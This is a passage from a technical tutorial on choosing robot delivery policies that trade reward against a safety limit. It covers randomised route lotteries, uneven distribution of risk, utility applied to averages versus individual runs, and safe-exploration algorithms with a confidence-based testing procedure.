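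These calculations assume independent trials, but *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may share equipment or operators. Suppose the 900 trips are spread evenly over 30 days, and outcomes on the same day have a correlation of 0.1 because of the weather. The data then contain about as much information as 230 independent trips, and the standard error is almost 0.02. Conditions may also change after testing. GS and colleagues therefore repeat their tests with different amounts of sensor and actuator noise, and record the levels at which the policy still passes.

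### Is a lottery acceptable?

With a required safety of 0.95, the best lottery picks route A with probability 5/9 and route C with probability 4/9. For a fleet of 1,000 robots, the owner could send 556 along A and 444 along C, or send all of them along B. The table compares these plans with a single draw that sends the whole fleet along one route, assuming that accidents are independent.

| Plan | Expected failures | Usual outcome | Expected total reward |
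|---|---|---|---|
| All robots on B | 50 | 36 to 64 failures | 5,000 |
| 556 on A and 444 on C | 50 | 37 to 63 failures | 5,552 |
| One draw for the whole fleet | 50 | About 10 or about 100 failures | 5,556 |

The case for splitting the fleet is that it earns about 550 units (11%) more reward than B with the same expected number of failures.

The argument against the split is that it distributes risk unevenly. About 44 of the 50 failures happen on route C, so people who live along that road face most of the danger. Haugen and Rausand distinguish between using resources as efficiently as possible for society as a whole and ensuring that nobody's risk exceeds a given level. The split does well on efficiency, but a 5% limit on each robot's failure probability would rule it out and still allow route B.

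Randomly reassigning each robot to a route every day spreads the risk among robots and their customers. Over 100 days, each robot then averages about five failures, whereas under a permanent assignment some average one and others ten. Daily reassignment doesn't reduce the risk to people along route C, because about 444 robots still pass them every day.

Predictability is another concern. Röpke and colleagues warn that randomised policies may have catastrophic outcomes in safety-critical settings. For example, the single draw for the whole fleet has the same expected number of failures as the other plans, but it carries a 4/9 chance of about 100 failures on the same day. An average over lotteries does not distinguish this plan from one that draws separately for each robot.

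The average is harder to use as a justification when a single robot makes a single trip. The risk of an accident is 5% before the draw but either 1% or 10% after it, and everyone can know which. If the draw picks C, the owner has to go ahead with a trip twice as risky as the stated limit. Redrawing until A comes up would mean the robot never takes C, so the reward would fall to 2.

*Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) describes the same feature as potentially surprising. It studies policies that must meet one long-run requirement with a given probability while making another as likely as possible. An optimal policy may choose at random at the start between a safer policy and a more effective one, then follow the chosen policy forever. In one example, an agent can choose a safe action or one that leads to an unsafe state 40% of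 the time. To achieve 90% safety, it takes the risky action with probability 1/4. As with hard limits, randomizing doesn't help if the requirement must hold with probability 1.

An owner can limit the inequality by setting two thresholds. Haugen and Rausand recommend criteria for both the average risk and activities with high risk. For example, the owner could require an average safety of 0.95 and a safety of at least 0.92 on every route the lottery might pick. This rules out C and leaves lotteries between A and B. The best choice is then to use B every time, which yields 0.56 fewer units per trip than the unrestricted lottery.

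### How preferences decide

If the owner's utility depends on expected reward and safety, and strictly increases with both, the best policy is on the Pareto frontier, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains. The form of the utility then determines which point on the frontier is best.

In the strictest form, lexicographic ordering, the owner compares policies on safety and considers reward only to break ties. This always selects route A, but it would prefer a route with a safety of 0.991 and no reward over route A. Many people who put safety first probably want to reach a certain level of safety and then maximise reward. Wagner and colleagues note that lexicographic orderings can express only requirements that must hold with certainty, so a limit such as 0.95 needs a constraint.

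Another owner might have a fixed exchange rate between reward and safety. Public bodies use such rates when they put a value on preventing a death. Haugen and Rausand put this value at about 25 million Norwegian kroner for transport in Norway and 20 to 100 million for the offshore industry, with up to 500 million in extreme cases. They explain that the figure represents willingness to pay for a reduction in risk, not the price of a life.

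A fixed rate, like the earlier penalty per accident, selects only C or A. But an owner who really values accidents at a fixed rate has no reason to want B. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) observes that developers often set weights in advance and adjust them by trial and error. Such adjustment is difficult here because a small change in the rate can move the choice from one end of the frontier to the other.

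The owner can end up choosing route B if the penalty per accident rises with the risk. Haugen and Rausand report that the British Health and Safety Executive multiplies the value of preventing a death by ten when the risk is close to the upper acceptable limit. Suppose the owner applies a penalty of 50 units per accident for the first five percentage points of risk and 500 units beyond that. Route B is then worth the most, at 2.5, compared with 1.5 for route A and −17.5 for route C.

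### Average results or individual runs

When utility is not linear, it matters whether the owner applies it to the average result or to each run. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving taxi that serves two neighbourhoods. It starts in the first and has three time intervals left before it must recharge. A ride within a neighbourhood takes one interval, and so does driving between the two. The taxi can give three rides in the first neighbourhood, one in each, or two in the second, written as (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2).

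No choice of weights makes (1, 1) the best option. If a ride in the first neighbourhood has weight w₁ and a ride in the second has weight w₂, (1, 1) beats (3, 0) only if w₂ > 2w₁, and beats (0, 2) only if w₁ > w₂. Peng and colleagues therefore consider Nash welfare, which for two neighbourhoods is the square root of the product of their rides. It is 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for the other two options, so maximizing it selects (1, 1).

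If the taxi may use a lottery, the answer depends on the order of averaging. An even lottery between (3, 0) and (0, 2) averages (1.5, 1).

| Policy | Utility of the average result | Average utility of each run |
|---|---|---|
| One ride in each neighbourhood | 1 | 1 |
| Even lottery between (3, 0) and (0, 2) | 1.22 | 0 |

The lottery is better if people care about service over many shifts, since both neighbourhoods then get rides regularly. It is worthless if they care about each shift, because one neighbourhood gets nothing in every shift. *AETDICE* (2026) gives a two-step problem with the same conflict. The utility of the average is highest for an even mixture of two actions, while the average utility is highest for taking a third action every time.

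Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, suggest how to choose between these measures. A company that processes many videos a day can reasonably look at its average power use, speed and delay. A patient who will have a treatment only once has no further treatments to average over, and so should care about the utility of the possible outcomes.

The distinction can make a dominated policy the best choice. Suppose the delivery robot earns its reward only on a safe trip, so the payment is about 2.0 for A, 5.3 for B and 11.1 for C. The owner values each payment at its square root, since extra money matters less as the amount grows, and counts an accident as a loss of 18 on the same scale. The expected utility per trip is 1.23 for A, 1.28 for B and 1.20 for C. A lottery between A and C can dominate B in expected reward and safety, but its expected utility is a weighted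 average of 1.23 and 1.20, which is always lower than B's. The frontier in this example uses expected reward, which is the wrong quantity for this owner.

Sometimes both kinds of utility matter in the same problem. Mertens and colleagues describe a company that assigns three employees to three tasks with toxic substances. More skilled employees absorb smaller doses. Apart from random variation, the most skilled employee receives 17.5 units a day on the most toxic task, which is below 25, the midpoint of the curve for immediate harm. Over 30 days this adds up to 525 units, which is above 400, the midpoint of the monthly curve. Giving the next most skilled employee a turn reduces this total but exposes that employee to 28 units in a day. Mertens and colleagues argue that a responsible employer has to consider all the timescales together, and that existing methods each handle only one.

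### Learning without breaking the limit

To estimate the frontier, a learner normally has to try policies before it knows whether they are safe. Li and colleagues address this problem for learners with several rewards and limits on expected cost. Their algorithm starts with a policy that it already knows to be strictly safer than required. At the start of each episode, it chooses at random between this policy and the one it is currently learning. The probability of choosing the known policy is

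(u − τ) / (u − c),

where τ is the cost limit, c is the cost of the known policy and u is a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost. If u is already within the limit, the algorithm uses the new policy every time.

In the robot example, suppose the limit on the probability of an accident is 0.05 and the owner knows that the probability is 0.01 on route A. The learner has little data on route C, and its pessimistic estimate there is 0.13. The learner therefore takes A with probability 0.08/0.12, or 2/3. As it gathers more data, the estimate falls towards the true value of 0.10, and the probability of taking A falls towards 5/9, as in the optimal lottery.

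Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm executes meets the limits. The lottery counts as a single policy here, so individual trips along C still carry a 10% risk. The gap between the final policy and the best safe one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of episodes. Learning is fast only if the known safe policy is well within the limits. Halving its margin quadruples one of the main terms in the error bound, which takes 16 times as many episodes to offset. If no safe policy is known at the start, the learner may break the limits while it looks for one, but the total violation stays below a constant however many episodes it runs.

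One version of the algorithm explores once and can then compute a safe policy for any preference among the rewards. The owner can compare different trade-offs between speed and energy use, for example, without further trials, but the safety limits must be set before exploration begins. The theory relies on the convexity that randomised policies provide, and Li and colleagues leave deterministic policies to future work, so the guarantees don't cover a robot that must commit to a single route.

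### A short procedure

A practitioner facing a frontier with jumps could proceed as follows:

1. Decide whether the safety limit applies to the fleet's average, to each robot or to every run, and whether lotteries are acceptable.
2. Write down a minimum level of safety before computing the frontier.
3. Compute the best reward from that minimum upward, including the exact safety of each policy found. Raise the threshold wherever doing so costs nothing.
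4. Compare all the remaining policies with each other, since checking only the next step can miss a better policy further along.
5. Choose the number of test runs in advance, or use a sequential test. Test the shortlisted policies on fresh runs and keep those whose confidence bounds meet the limit.
6. Pick the one with the highest utility, applied to the average for a policy that will run many times and to individual runs where each outcome matters by itself.
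7. Repeat the tests when the robot, its surroundings or its workload changes.
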